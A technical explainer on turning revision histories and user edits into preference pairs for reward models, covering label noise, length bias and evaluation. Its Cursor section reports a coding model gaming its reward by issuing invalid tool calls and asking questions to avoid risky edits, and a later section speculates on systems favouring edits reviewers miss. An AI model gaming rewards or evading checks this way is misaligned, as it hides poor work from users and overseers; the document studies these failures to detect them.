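A law's stated purpose needs checking against its text. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, report that Greek laws promoted as simplifications could be complex and ambiguous. Their complexity score counts references to other laws and phrases that introduce exceptions. They chose the score's weights themselves, and experts have not yet checked the judgments of ambiguity, which came from a language model, so the score is better for choosing laws to inspect than for labeling them.

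Greek legislators often put amendments in bills about unrelated subjects, so a correction to a labor law may appear in a law with an unrelated title. To find these corrections, a builder should search all later legislation for references to the amended article.

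## Building preference pairs from a history

To train a reward model on records like these, a builder has to choose pairs of versions, mark one version in each pair as preferred, and decide which pairs to leave out. Most published methods mark the later version as preferred. They differ mainly in which revisions they keep, and so in which errors remain.

### Anthropic's Wikipedia pairs

In 2021, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed an early large-scale method for training reward models with fewer human comparisons. They added a stage called preference model pre-training. The model learned first from ordinary text, then from millions of pairs drawn from existing votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit and from Wikipedia's edit history, and finally from a much smaller set of task-specific comparisons.

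For Wikipedia, they looked for edits marked in the comments as reverting "suspected vandalism". They treated the restored text as preferred and the text it replaced as rejected. They made one pair for each section an edit had changed, which kept the texts short, and removed links, citations, tables and image placeholders. This gave 1.4 million training pairs.

Each pair labels the later version as preferred, but pairs come only from kinds of revision where there is good reason to expect the later version to be better. A vandal's edit normally produces no pair, so the dataset avoids the contradictory labels that come from treating every revision as an improvement.

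Some labels are still wrong because they depend on the comment, which can be mistaken or false. The pairs also cover a narrow range of quality, so a model can learn from them that an article is better without an insult, but not which of two competent paragraphs is clearer. Since the researchers removed citations, the model could not learn that adding a source improves a text.

They then changed the form of the labels. Suppose A is the restored text and B the vandalized one. Instead of training on "A beats B", they put a word in front of each text and made two new pairs:

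- "GOOD" followed by A beats "BAD" followed by A.
- "BAD" followed by B beats "GOOD" followed by B.

The model learns whether "good" or "bad" fits each text instead of comparing A with B directly. With 500 pairs for the final stage, models pre-trained on these labels were on average 5 percentage points more accurate on later tasks than models pre-trained on rankings. With 5,000 pairs, the advantage was 2 points.

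This surprised some of the researchers. Their explanation is that a model may have to unlearn a ranking from one source when it moves to the next task. For example, the order of Reddit comments by votes may have little to do with the order of summaries by quality. Good/bad labels teach the model a less detailed ordering, so it may have less to unlearn.

An experiment tested this idea with 676 two-letter symbols in an arbitrary order. Some models first learned a scrambled version of the order and then the correct one. The more scrambled the first order was, the more examples they needed, and beyond some point they did worse than a model with no pre-training. Splitting the symbols into a good half and a bad half worked about as well as a moderately scrambled order. So if the first ranking is close to the final one, keeping it is better than splitting the symbols into halves.

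Good/bad labels are a problem for revision data because they imply more than the original pair, which only ranks one version above the other. A badly written article is better than the same article with an insult in it, but the restored version is labeled "good" despite the bad writing. The same problem arises with reverted bug fixes.

The smaller final dataset was necessary because reverted vandalism reveals little about which summary or answer a person would prefer. Pre-training reduced the number of final pairs the models needed, but they still needed some. With 500 final pairs, pre-training clearly helped only models with more than about a billion parameters, and with 5,000 the benefit was smaller.

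It also helped much less when the models learned only to pick the winning text in each pair. Askell and colleagues got better results by also training them to predict the words of the winning text. They suspect that the models trained only to pick winners had learned trivial features, such as length or how often certain words appear.

### Turning commits into pairs

In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe CodeFavor, a method for training models to choose between two pieces of code. In a footnote, they justify using commits on the grounds that software develops toward improvement, so later code is "oftentimes better".

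They started with 22,469 Python commits and had a language model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, process each one in three steps:

1. Explain what changed.
2. Decide whether the change is meaningful, and discard the commit if it is trivial or ambiguous.
3. Rewrite both versions to bring out the change, write an instruction that both could answer, and name the criterion on which the new version is better.

The model discarded 8.1% of the commits as unclear. In the remaining 20,641 pairs, the rewritten later version always wins.

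This filter removes unclear changes but not harmful ones. The third step has the model describe how the new code improves on the old, and no step lets it answer that the new code is not an improvement. OpenSSL's heartbeat feature had an obvious purpose, so a commit like the one that added it could pass the filter and count as an improvement.

The rewriting also means that the code in the final pair is no longer exactly what a developer wrote and reviewed, and the project's own tests may not run on it. If the model corrects a mistake in one version while rewriting it, the pair no longer matches the history.

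About two thirds of CodeFavor's training pairs come from model revisions rather than commits. A small model wrote a solution, and Llama3-70B-Instruct reviewed it, then revised it unless the first attempt was judged good enough. The revision is labeled as preferred, which assumes that a stronger model improves a weaker model's work. The researchers removed comments from this code because a model's comments can make faulty code "sound right".

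Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, also let the later version of a commit win, but they use stricter filters. They start with commits that change a single file and use classifiers to find those relevant to one of five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. A commit must then pass these checks:

- It belongs to a merged pull request, so someone with authority over the project accepted it.
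- Nobody reverted it.
- The project has at least 15 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks), 5 contributors and 10 reported issues.
- Several language models agree that the change has one clear purpose.

The last check deals with tangled commits. Labeling each pair by criterion also specifies in what respect one version is better. If a commit makes a program faster but harder to read, the new version can be labeled better for speed without being labeled better overall.

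Developers usually repair a bad commit with a follow-up fix instead of reverting it, so the check for reverts catches few faulty changes and the other checks have to find the rest.

The language models that check the commits are told which file is old and which is new. They are also given the developer's commit message, with a warning that it may be inaccurate. They rate the change from 1 to 5 on the chosen criterion, and the lowest rating covers changes that make the code worse. The models can therefore reject a regression, which is an advantage over CodeFavor. But they can't choose the old version as the better one, and the developer's stated intent may raise their ratings.

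The filters apply to the commit pairs in both the benchmark and the training data. To prevent overlap between the two, Paul and colleagues used different repositories for each, with training commits from before March 2019 and benchmark commits from June 2019 to January 2021. They also removed any training example whose prompt shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt.

However, commit pairs make up just under 40% of the benchmark and just over a third of the 350,000 or so training pairs. The merge and revert checks don't apply to the rest. These are the main sources of the training pairs:

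| Source | Pairs | Which code wins |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered GitHub commits | 126,586 | The later version |
| Code search data | 77,153 | The matching result, over a near miss |
| Code with bugs added by a model | 54,969 | The original |
| Security fixes written by a model | 37,690 | The fixed version |
| Programming problems with measured time or memory use | 38,603 | The solution that is at least five times as efficient |

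In the third row, the later version is the rejected one. Such pairs help balance the commits, because a model can't get them right by preferring code that looks recently edited. But bugs that a model inserts on request may differ from the ones developers introduce by accident.

The shared filters also limit what the benchmark can show. If the language models wrongly approve a certain kind of change, that error will appear in both the training pairs and the benchmark's commit pairs, so a model that has learned the error will score well.

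### Pairs from people correcting AI output

When people edit an AI model's draft because they need the result, their changes have fewer possible explanations. They know what the text is for, have read the draft, and will use the final version. A stranger who revises a Wikipedia sentence two years after it was written, by contrast, may be updating a fact, applying a new style rule or continuing a dispute.

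*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* describes another difference. In an ordinary comparison, a person chooses between two existing texts, which is hard when both are plausible. A translator who corrects a machine's draft already has a preference before writing the second text, and writes it to improve on the first.

An automatic quality measure supports the label, at least on average. The corrected German translations in the test data scored 95.6, and the machine's drafts scored 92.8. For Russian, the scores were 95.3 and 93.1.

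Translators left 6.4% of the German training examples and 56.7% of the Russian ones unchanged. Two identical texts get the same score, so training on them as a preference pair has no effect. The researchers kept these examples because they also trained the model to imitate the final translation. An unchanged draft can be evidence that it was good enough, provided someone checked it. In a writing assistant's logs, a draft may be unchanged because the user lost interest and closed the window.

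Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, work out when a user's edit can count as a preference. Their main assumption is a balance between edits in opposite directions:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

Here x is the request, q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a user who receives y will turn it into y′, and π* is the ideal model for that user. Suppose the ideal model would write a certain short email four times as often as a certain long one. Then a user who receives the long email must be four times as likely to turn it into the short one as a user who receives the short email is to make the reverse edit. If this holds for all pairs of texts, the resulting preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

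The assumption is convenient but could easily fail. Deleting a paragraph takes a second, while writing one takes several minutes. Users may therefore shorten drafts more often than they lengthen them, even if they like both lengths equally. A reward model trained on these edits would learn to prefer short text. Users also add facts that the model could not have known, such as the time of a meeting in an email. The edited email is better for them, but a model trained on many such pairs could learn to invent meeting times.

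A user may also stop before the text is as good as it could be. The pair can still be correct, since a partly improved email is better than the draft, but treating the edited text as ideal would be a mistake. Misra and colleagues tested this with language models acting as users, some of which corrected everything they disliked and some only part of it. They then trained writing models directly on the edits and measured how much editing the new drafts needed relative to their length, so lower numbers are better.

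| Training method | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Learn from preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation worked well for summaries when users had made full edits but hardly helped when the edits were partial. Preference pairs worked better with partial edits, but with full edits they made the summaries worse than no training did. No method was best everywhere, so it makes sense to store the request, the draft and the edited text together so that any method can be used later. The users were simulated, and real users may behave differently.

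Professional writers can also edit a model's responses directly, which gives the label more authority. But CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* that such editing often takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale. Instead, they had people mark the passages they liked or disliked and give reasons, and a model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time.

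This produced 277 chains of versions, with 1,303 steps in total. Marking passages in two responses and choosing between the responses took 455 seconds on average, compared with 419 seconds for choosing alone, so the extra pairs took little additional human time.

The chains can be used to compare adjacent and distant pairs directly. The researchers trained models on different sets of pairs, had people compare the results, and reported Elo ratings, in which a higher number means a model wins more often.

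| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate responses, ranked by a person | 277 | 1465 |
| First version and first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| First and last versions | 277 | 1612 |
| Adjacent versions, sampled | 277 | 1620 |
| Adjacent versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

The 22-point difference between all adjacent pairs and first-to-last pairs corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons and is not statistically significant. Any benefit from the intermediate steps was therefore small, even though including them gave almost five times as many pairs.

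CH-Wang and colleagues also doubt that every step is an improvement. A response halfway through a chain may mix the old style with the new one and be worse than both the first response and the last. The evidence is weaker here than for a translator's correction, because the person only identified the problem and the model decided how to fix it.

Each of these corrections shows what one person wanted. One user may change formal English to casual while another does the opposite, so anyone combining many users' edits should record the user or group with each pair.

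### Relabeling by a strong model

Nobody can ask the original editors of an old history what they wanted, so many builders have a strong language model check the labels. They use a model rather than people mainly because of cost. In the CodeFavor study, a developer needed 7.8 minutes on average to compare two pieces of code. Even with three developers for each pair, 15% to 40% of the tasks remained unsolved, depending on the criterion. The developers tended to be more accurate than models on correctness but less accurate on efficiency and security.

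A model judge can catch spam, broken sentences and edits that delete half a page. It can also find pairs in which the older version is clearly better. The filters in CodeFavor and Themis can at most discard such pairs.

Keeping only the pairs in which the judge picks the later version can make the labels more accurate, if the judge's mistakes tend not to fall on the pairs where the later version is worse. Suppose the later version is better in 80% of pairs and the judge picks the better version 90% of the time. If the judge's errors are independent of which version is better, it picks the later version correctly in 72% of pairs and wrongly in 2%. The builder keeps 74% of the pairs, and about 97% of those have correct labels.

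But the errors may overlap. If Wikipedia's editors and the judge both favor formal wording, for example, they will tend to be wrong about the same pairs. Suppose both are wrong on 8% of pairs instead of 2%, while each is as accurate overall as before. The builder now keeps 86% of the pairs, but only 91% of those labels are correct. More agreement between the judge and the history can therefore mean the filter is working less well.

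Filtering also changes whose preferences the dataset contains, because it keeps the editors' preferences only where the judge shares them. In the first example, the discarded pairs include the 8% of all pairs in which the history was right and the judge was wrong. An editor may have known that a technical term was incorrect, for instance, while the judge preferred the smoother sentence. Those pairs could have taught a model something it couldn't learn from the judge.

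Reversing the label whenever the judge disagrees with it avoids losing pairs, but every label then matches the judge's choice. The history supplies only the texts, so describing the result as human preference data would be misleading.

A model judge should work under the same conditions as a human in a blind audit. Liu and colleagues included each training pair in both orders because models can favor one position. The same precaution works for a judge if it compares each pair twice, with the positions swapped, and its answer counts only when it picks the same version both times. People should then check a sample of the discarded pairs as well as the kept ones, because the kept pairs alone can't show what the judge's preferences removed.

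### A procedure for building the pairs

The order of the steps matters, because some errors are hard to undo once the versions have become separate pairs.

1. Save one release of the history and write down what "better" should mean for the model's intended use.
2. Divide the pages, projects or bills into training and test sets before making any pairs. Keep copies and forks (separate projects that started from the same code) with the originals.
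3. Find the reverts and replace each detour with one pair, in which the restored version wins. In code, merge quick repairs with the commits they repair.
4. Leave out changes that are too recent for others to have had time to undo them.
5. Set aside mutual reverts, factual updates and mass reformatting. For bills, also set aside amendments that members withdrew or never decided on.
6. Cut each pair down to the changed passage and give both versions the same surrounding text. Split edits that make several unrelated changes, or drop them.
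7. Remove names, dates, edit summaries and automatic messages. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) lists bots' standard text and status labels on pull requests among the markers that preference models picked up.
8. Limit the number of pairs from each page or project.
9. Check the winners with evidence that doesn't depend on the order of the versions, such as tests for code or a blind judge for prose.
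10. Have people judge a random sample of each edit type blind. Drop or relabel the types in which the later version often fails to win.
11. Store the revision IDs, the original order, every label and its source, and the reason for each exclusion.

The second step prevents a common kind of leak. Suppose a page has four versions and the builder assigns pairs to the training and test sets at random. The model may train on "v2 beats v1" and "v4 beats v3" and then be tested on "v3 beats v2". Both texts already appeared in training, v2 as a winner and v3 as a loser. The leak is worse with pairs of non-adjacent versions, since "v3 beats v1" follows from "v2 beats v1" and "v3 beats v2". Test accuracy will then be higher than accuracy on a new page.

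The waiting time in the fourth step should depend on the source. For Wikimedia's wikis, the late reverts that xcollazo counted are a reason to wait a year, which excludes little of a history that covers more than twenty years. For code, the wait should be at least the three months that Yan and colleagues left out, and it does not replace testing.

| Choice | Reasonable default | When to do something else |
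|---|---|---|
| Adjacent or distant pairs | Adjacent pairs, after removing detours | Use the first and last versions if the intermediate ones are unfinished. Check distant pairs separately, since errors can add up |
| Ties | Drop pairs that are identical apart from spacing | If judges call two different texts equal, include the pair in both directions at half weight, which pulls the scores together |
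| Disputed pages | Drop the mutual reverts and keep the undisputed edits | Keep the disputed pairs if the model can take the group as an input or predict disagreement |
| Waiting time before a change counts as kept | One year for wikis, at least three months for code | On quiet pages, also require several different later editors |
| Splitting the data | By whole page, project or bill | Also use later dates for the test set if the model will judge new material |

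## What a reward model learns from these pairs, and how to test it

Even a carefully built dataset will contain some wrong labels. How much harm they do depends largely on whether they follow a pattern. A reward model can learn to rank texts correctly from data in which a fifth of the labels are wrong at random. But if the wrong labels tend to favor longer text, the model will learn to favor longer text, and more data of the same kind won't correct this.

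### Random errors mostly average out

Suppose readers prefer text y to text x with probability P, and chance flips each label with probability e. The label then favors y in two cases. Either readers prefer y and the label is intact, which has probability (1 − e)P, or readers prefer x and chance has flipped the label, which has probability e(1 − P). Adding these gives

observed preference = e + (1 − 2e)P

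If 90% of readers prefer y and 20% of labels flip, the labels favor y in 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74% of comparisons. They would still favor y in most comparisons at any flip rate e below 50%. *ROPO* (2024) derives the same formula for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a writing model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Noise shrinks the gap between the scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90% preference means a gap of 2.20 and a 74% preference means a gap of 1.05. The model still gets the order right, but with less confidence. A builder who knows e can reverse the formula to recover P, and *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects for a known flip rate during training.

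Experiments broadly support this, although noise does lower accuracy. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and their predicted probabilities moved toward 50%, as the formula implies. The paper calls the datasets extremely tolerant of noise, which seems generous for the worst case. If a model's best accuracy had been 70%, keeping 79% of it would leave about 55%, not far above guessing.

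In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used comparisons on a seven-point scale, with three degrees of preference for each text and a tie in the middle. They replaced some labels with random draws from the scale. Only three of the seven points favor the wrong text, so replacing half of the labels reverses about 21% of all labels.

| Labels replaced at random | Labels that favor the wrong text | Accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark |
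|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84% |
| 25% | about 11% | 80% |
| 50% | about 21% | 76% |
| 75% | about 32% | 72% |
| 100% | about 43% | 53% |

In the last row, as many labels are right as wrong and the rest are ties, so the model had nothing to learn from. DPO may be less tolerant of wrong labels. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that DPO's accuracy fell from 63.6% to 55.2% when 40% of the labels were flipped.

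Ordinary preference datasets are noisy too. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of chatbot comparisons, are noisy. For *RLTHF* (2025), researchers used a model to pick out suspect labels in the same dataset and flipped 25% of them, which improved the results of training. The figures differ because each depends on the method used to decide which labels are wrong. A history with 20% wrong labels would therefore not be unusually bad if the errors were random.

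### Errors that follow a feature do not

If e is above 50% for some kind of pair, 1 − 2e is negative and most labels favor the worse text. The model will then learn the wrong order for that kind of pair, even if e is low on average.

Most experiments on noise can't detect this problem, because they flip a fixed share of labels at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls this the standard protocol. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead flips labels based on features of the pair, such as the lengths of the two texts. With 40% of labels flipped, the accuracy of a small DPO model fell from 68% to 52% on one dataset, and from 99% to 59% on another in which the winning answers were much better than the losing ones.

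They then trained a second model to estimate which labels had been flipped, and accuracy returned to 71% and 99%. But the second model used some of the same features that had determined the flips. Someone who doesn't know which features caused the errors may not recover as much accuracy.

Length is a likely culprit in revision histories, since people often add more than they remove. Suppose the later version is longer in 70% of pairs, while blind judges favor the later version in 60% of pairs whatever its length. A model that always picks the longer text does this:

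| | Share of pairs | Model picks | Matches the history label | Matches the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later version is longer | 70% | Later | 100% | 60% |
| Later version is shorter | 30% | Earlier | 0% | 40% |
| All pairs | 100% | | 70% | 54% |

The model predicts the history labels fairly well but agrees with the judges little more often than chance. Overall, 40% of the labels disagree with the judges. That share is 22% when the judges prefer the longer text and 61% when they prefer the shorter one, so most of the labels are wrong in the cases where the model most needs correcting.

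The error also distorts the size of the scores. A Bradley–Terry model with length as its only input would score the longer text higher by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the model were fitted to the judges' choices instead, the difference would be log(0.54/0.46), or 0.16.

### The surface cues that reward models learn

Anthropic's early experiments may have shown this problem. Askell and colleagues suspected that some of their models had learned trivial features from extra training, though they did not test this directly. When given very few examples of a new task, these models did better than models that had skipped the extra training, but with more examples they did worse.

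Later work tests such cues by changing one feature while keeping quality the same. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) collected three answers to each of a set of school math problems: a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a verbose correct answer (477 words) and an incorrect answer (184 words). A good reward model should prefer the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often at either length.

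Of the five reward models tested, the oldest favored long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The models also penalized admissions of uncertainty, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when a correct answer began with one.

Reward models also use flattery as a cue. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), adding a flattering opening to some of the test answers, both good and bad, lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points.

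Cleaner labels don't necessarily remove these habits. Afsharrad and colleagues also tested their models on RM-Bench, where the better answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the worse answer has it in hard pairs. With no added noise, accuracy was 86% on the easy pairs and 42% on the hard ones, worse than guessing. Replacing a quarter of the labels at random left both figures almost unchanged, so style was a bigger problem for this model than a moderate amount of random noise.

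Revision data adds its own cues, such as links, mentions of later years and a site's preferred spellings, which tend to build up as a page ages.

### What optimization does to a small error

A writing model trained against a reward model learns to produce whatever scores well. The usual method rewards high scores but penalizes the writing model for moving away from its starting behavior. In the ideal result, the probability of each text is proportional to

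starting probability × exp(r / β)

where r is the text's score and β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β means harder optimization.

The table shows how often the trained model would produce the longer of two drafts that differ only in length and were equally likely at the start. It uses the two leads from the example above.

| β | Lead of 0.16, from the judges | Lead of 0.85, from the history |
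|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 99% |

A moderate preference in the training labels has become a near-certain one. Random noise has roughly the opposite effect, since it shrinks the gaps between rewards and leaves the writing model closer to where it started.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same process and names writing style, especially length, as the most commonly exploited weakness. Models pad their answers with repetition, formatting and empty phrases. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), a score based only on length and topic correlated above 0.9 with length, and a model trained to maximize it wrote longer and longer text. Refitting the score as the model's outputs changed during training cut the gap between the model's lengths and the human experts' by more than 80%.

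Accuracy on pairs can understate the damage from wrong labels. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, flipping 10% of the labels in the cleaner dataset lowered accuracy only from 99% to 93.5%. But the trained model's answers then beat the starting model's in only 34% of comparisons, down from 87%. The other dataset showed no such drop, so the size of the effect is hard to predict from accuracy.

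### Cursor's training on user responses

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly on what happens to the model's edits. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor releases a version of the model, watches how users respond, converts the responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

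In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The model also responded about 10% faster. The gains are modest, but they come from people doing their own work, which is an advantage over simulated users.

The model also learned two ways to avoid penalties. One involved "tool calls", which the model must write in a fixed format to read files or run commands. At first the company discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The company fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

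The model's other, less obvious trick was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't be penalized for code it never wrote. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made it better to stop asking. Without a change, the editing rate would have dropped steeply. The company noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

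A model could appear to improve by asking questions instead of attempting hard edits. Suppose users make 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones, and keep 95% of the easy edits and 60% of the hard ones. They keep 81 of 100 edits. If the model instead answers half of the hard requests with a question, users keep 69 of 80 edits. The share kept rises from 81% to 86%, but users get less useful work. Any report of this share should therefore include the number of edits the model made and the number of requests it received.

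Jackson and colleagues reply that such tricks are harder to get away with when the users are real. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people who need working code will object. Each attempted trick, they write, "essentially becomes a bug report". Simulated training does have the problem too, as Cursor later reported unexpected reward hacking in the artificial tasks it had created for Composer 2.5.

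The reply is convincing for faults that users notice at once, such as getting a question when they asked for an edit. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, too soon to reflect a bug like Heartbleed, which went unnoticed for two years. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, a condition the company itself states.

### What optimizing for survival might favor

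A writing assistant can have the same incentive. Misra and colleagues gave their system the goal of minimizing the total amount users change its drafts. A draft the user leaves unchanged adds nothing to that total, whether the user liked it, missed an error or gave up.

This paragraph is inference, not a finding from these studies. A system rewarded for text that lasts could learn to write better text, or text that people are unlikely to check. Suppose later editors notice 80% of prominent edits and remove 15% of the good ones they notice. A good, prominent edit then has an 88% chance of surviving. If they notice only 10% of obscure edits and remove 90% of the bad ones they notice, a bad, obscure edit has a 91% chance of surviving, so a reward based only on survival would rank it above the good edit.

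Such a system might favor changes too small to be worth undoing, details that only a specialist could check, or pages that few people watch. In code, it might spread a change over so many files that removing it would break something else. The system could learn to do this without intending to deceive, because training would reinforce whatever changes lasted.

Counting an edit as surviving only after someone has examined the text gives some protection, as does sending a random sample of surviving edits to expert reviewers. Monitoring the system's behavior directly also helps, but it can only correct problems that someone notices. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes monitoring the model during training and sometimes adding rewards to correct new behaviors, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments.

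### A test set for the reward model

Held-out pairs from the same history contain the same errors as the training pairs, so testing on them can't show whether the model has learned to rely on a cue that the labels share. Paul and colleagues point out that training loss also poorly predicts how a reward model will perform in use. A useful test set needs several parts, each with its own score, because in an average, high scores on easy typo corrections could hide failure on everything else.

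**Held-out blind comparisons** should come from pages outside the training data. It helps to report the model's accuracy on the history labels, its accuracy on the judges' choices, and the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer text. A large gap between the first two, like the 70% and 54% in the example, means the model has learned to recognize later versions. With 500 pairs, the margin of error around 54% is about ±4 points, so the model might be no better than guessing at predicting the judges' choices.

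Pairs that the judges called equal are also useful for testing. If a model scores the later version clearly higher in most of them, it has probably learned the editors' habits. The remedy is to find which types of edit cause the gap, drop or relabel them, and finish training on a smaller set of blind judgments. Unlike a revision history, those judgments can record how much better one version is. When Afsharrad and colleagues used degrees of preference in training, errors on RewardBench fell from 433 to 282.

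A test set of known vandalism should include wrong dates and slanted sentences as well as insults, and a person should have confirmed every case. If the model fails on crude vandalism, that suggests the training data still contains contradictory pairs from reverts. If it catches insults but misses a changed date, it has learned the words vandals tend to use. More training pairs may not fix that, because nothing in the sentence shows that the date is wrong. Checking facts against a source is a better solution. The set should also include some good-faith edits that patrollers wrongly reverted, to check that the model doesn't treat every short, unformatted addition as damage.

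**Known regressions.** The older version is always the right choice in these pairs. Accuracy near 50% means that the model's scores don't reflect what the change does, while accuracy well below 50% means that the model gives higher scores to code that looks newer or more elaborate. The builder can add training pairs in which the older version wins, but should also run the tests whenever the model scores code and let a failed test override the score.

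**Pairs matched for length.** The builder needs three groups: pairs of nearly equal length, pairs in which the judges preferred the longer text, and pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. Here are three invented results:

| Model | Equal length | Longer text is better | Shorter text is better | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68% | 70% | 67% | None related to length |
| B | 56% | 88% | 27% | Rewards length |
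| C | 57% | 34% | 83% | Penalizes length |

The same approach works for links, headings, expressions of doubt and recent dates. Adding or removing one of these without changing the content should barely affect the score, unless that feature matters for the model's purpose.

One remedy is to reweight the training pairs. In the earlier example, each pair with a shorter later version would count 7/3 times as much, so that the longer text is labeled as better in exactly half of the weighted pairs. The judges would also prefer the longer text in half of them, so length would no longer help the model predict either set of labels.

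Stronger corrections can overshoot. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), reweighting by length alone raised accuracy on the hard pairs by 30 points to 72%, but lowered it on the easy pairs by 41 points to 46%. The researchers had not tuned this correction, so the result shows the risk of crude fixes but may not apply to every use of reweighting.

Another remedy works on a finished model. Fein and colleagues averaged the model's internal activations for verbose answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and so found a direction p that represents length. They then removed that component from each activation h before the model computed its score:

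h − (p · h)p

This greatly reduced the length bias in the math test without significantly lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. It also worked for expressions of doubt, but not for flattery of the user's opinions, which no single direction seemed to capture.

The test pairs should include rival wordings from edit wars, with judges from more than one side. If the judges are evenly split but the model gives one wording a large lead, its score doesn't reflect their disagreement. The builder should also check how often the model prefers the final wording. If the model prefers it in 70% of disputes and the judges in 50%, the model has learned which side was more persistent. The builder can remove the mutual reverts and retrain, or use a model that predicts disagreement. Until then, the builder shouldn't use the scores to decide anything on disputed pages.

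**Results by type of author.** The model may favor established editors even though it doesn't see names, because it may recognize a newcomer's style, and an author's power may have affected which edits were kept. To test for this, the builder should take edits that blind judges rated as equally good and compare how much each one raised the model's score. If established editors' edits raise it by 0.8 on average and newcomers' by 0.3, the model has probably learned the community's treatment of newcomers. Blind relabeling of newcomers' reverted edits would help correct this. AI-written text needs its own category because Fein and colleagues found that reward models favor or penalize the styles of particular language models regardless of content.

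### Testing what the optimized model writes

A reward model can pass all of these tests and still fail in use, because the writing model will produce texts unlike any in the test set. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, for example, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model with a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy had stayed at their original levels, so the attempt to fix one bias had caused another.

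They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of texts can always tell a successful fix from one that moves the problem elsewhere or goes too far, even if the tester knows the real quality of every text in the set. None of the 30 published methods they examined for reducing such biases reported enough evidence to show that it had worked.

The extra evidence has to come from the optimized outputs. An easy way to get it is best-of-N sampling, in which a writing model produces N drafts and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A builder can run this with N = 1, 4, 16 and 64 and have people compare the winners blind. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two different starting models and tracking length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. For a model trained on revisions, it makes sense to also track the number of links, the size of each edit and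 how often the system makes no edit.

If the judges' approval rises along with the score, the reward model works at that strength of optimization. If the score keeps rising but approval levels off or falls, the writing model is exploiting a flaw in the reward model. The builder should then go back to the last setting the judges liked, collect new blind comparisons of the outputs that the reward model scored too high, and retrain it on those comparisons before optimizing any harder.
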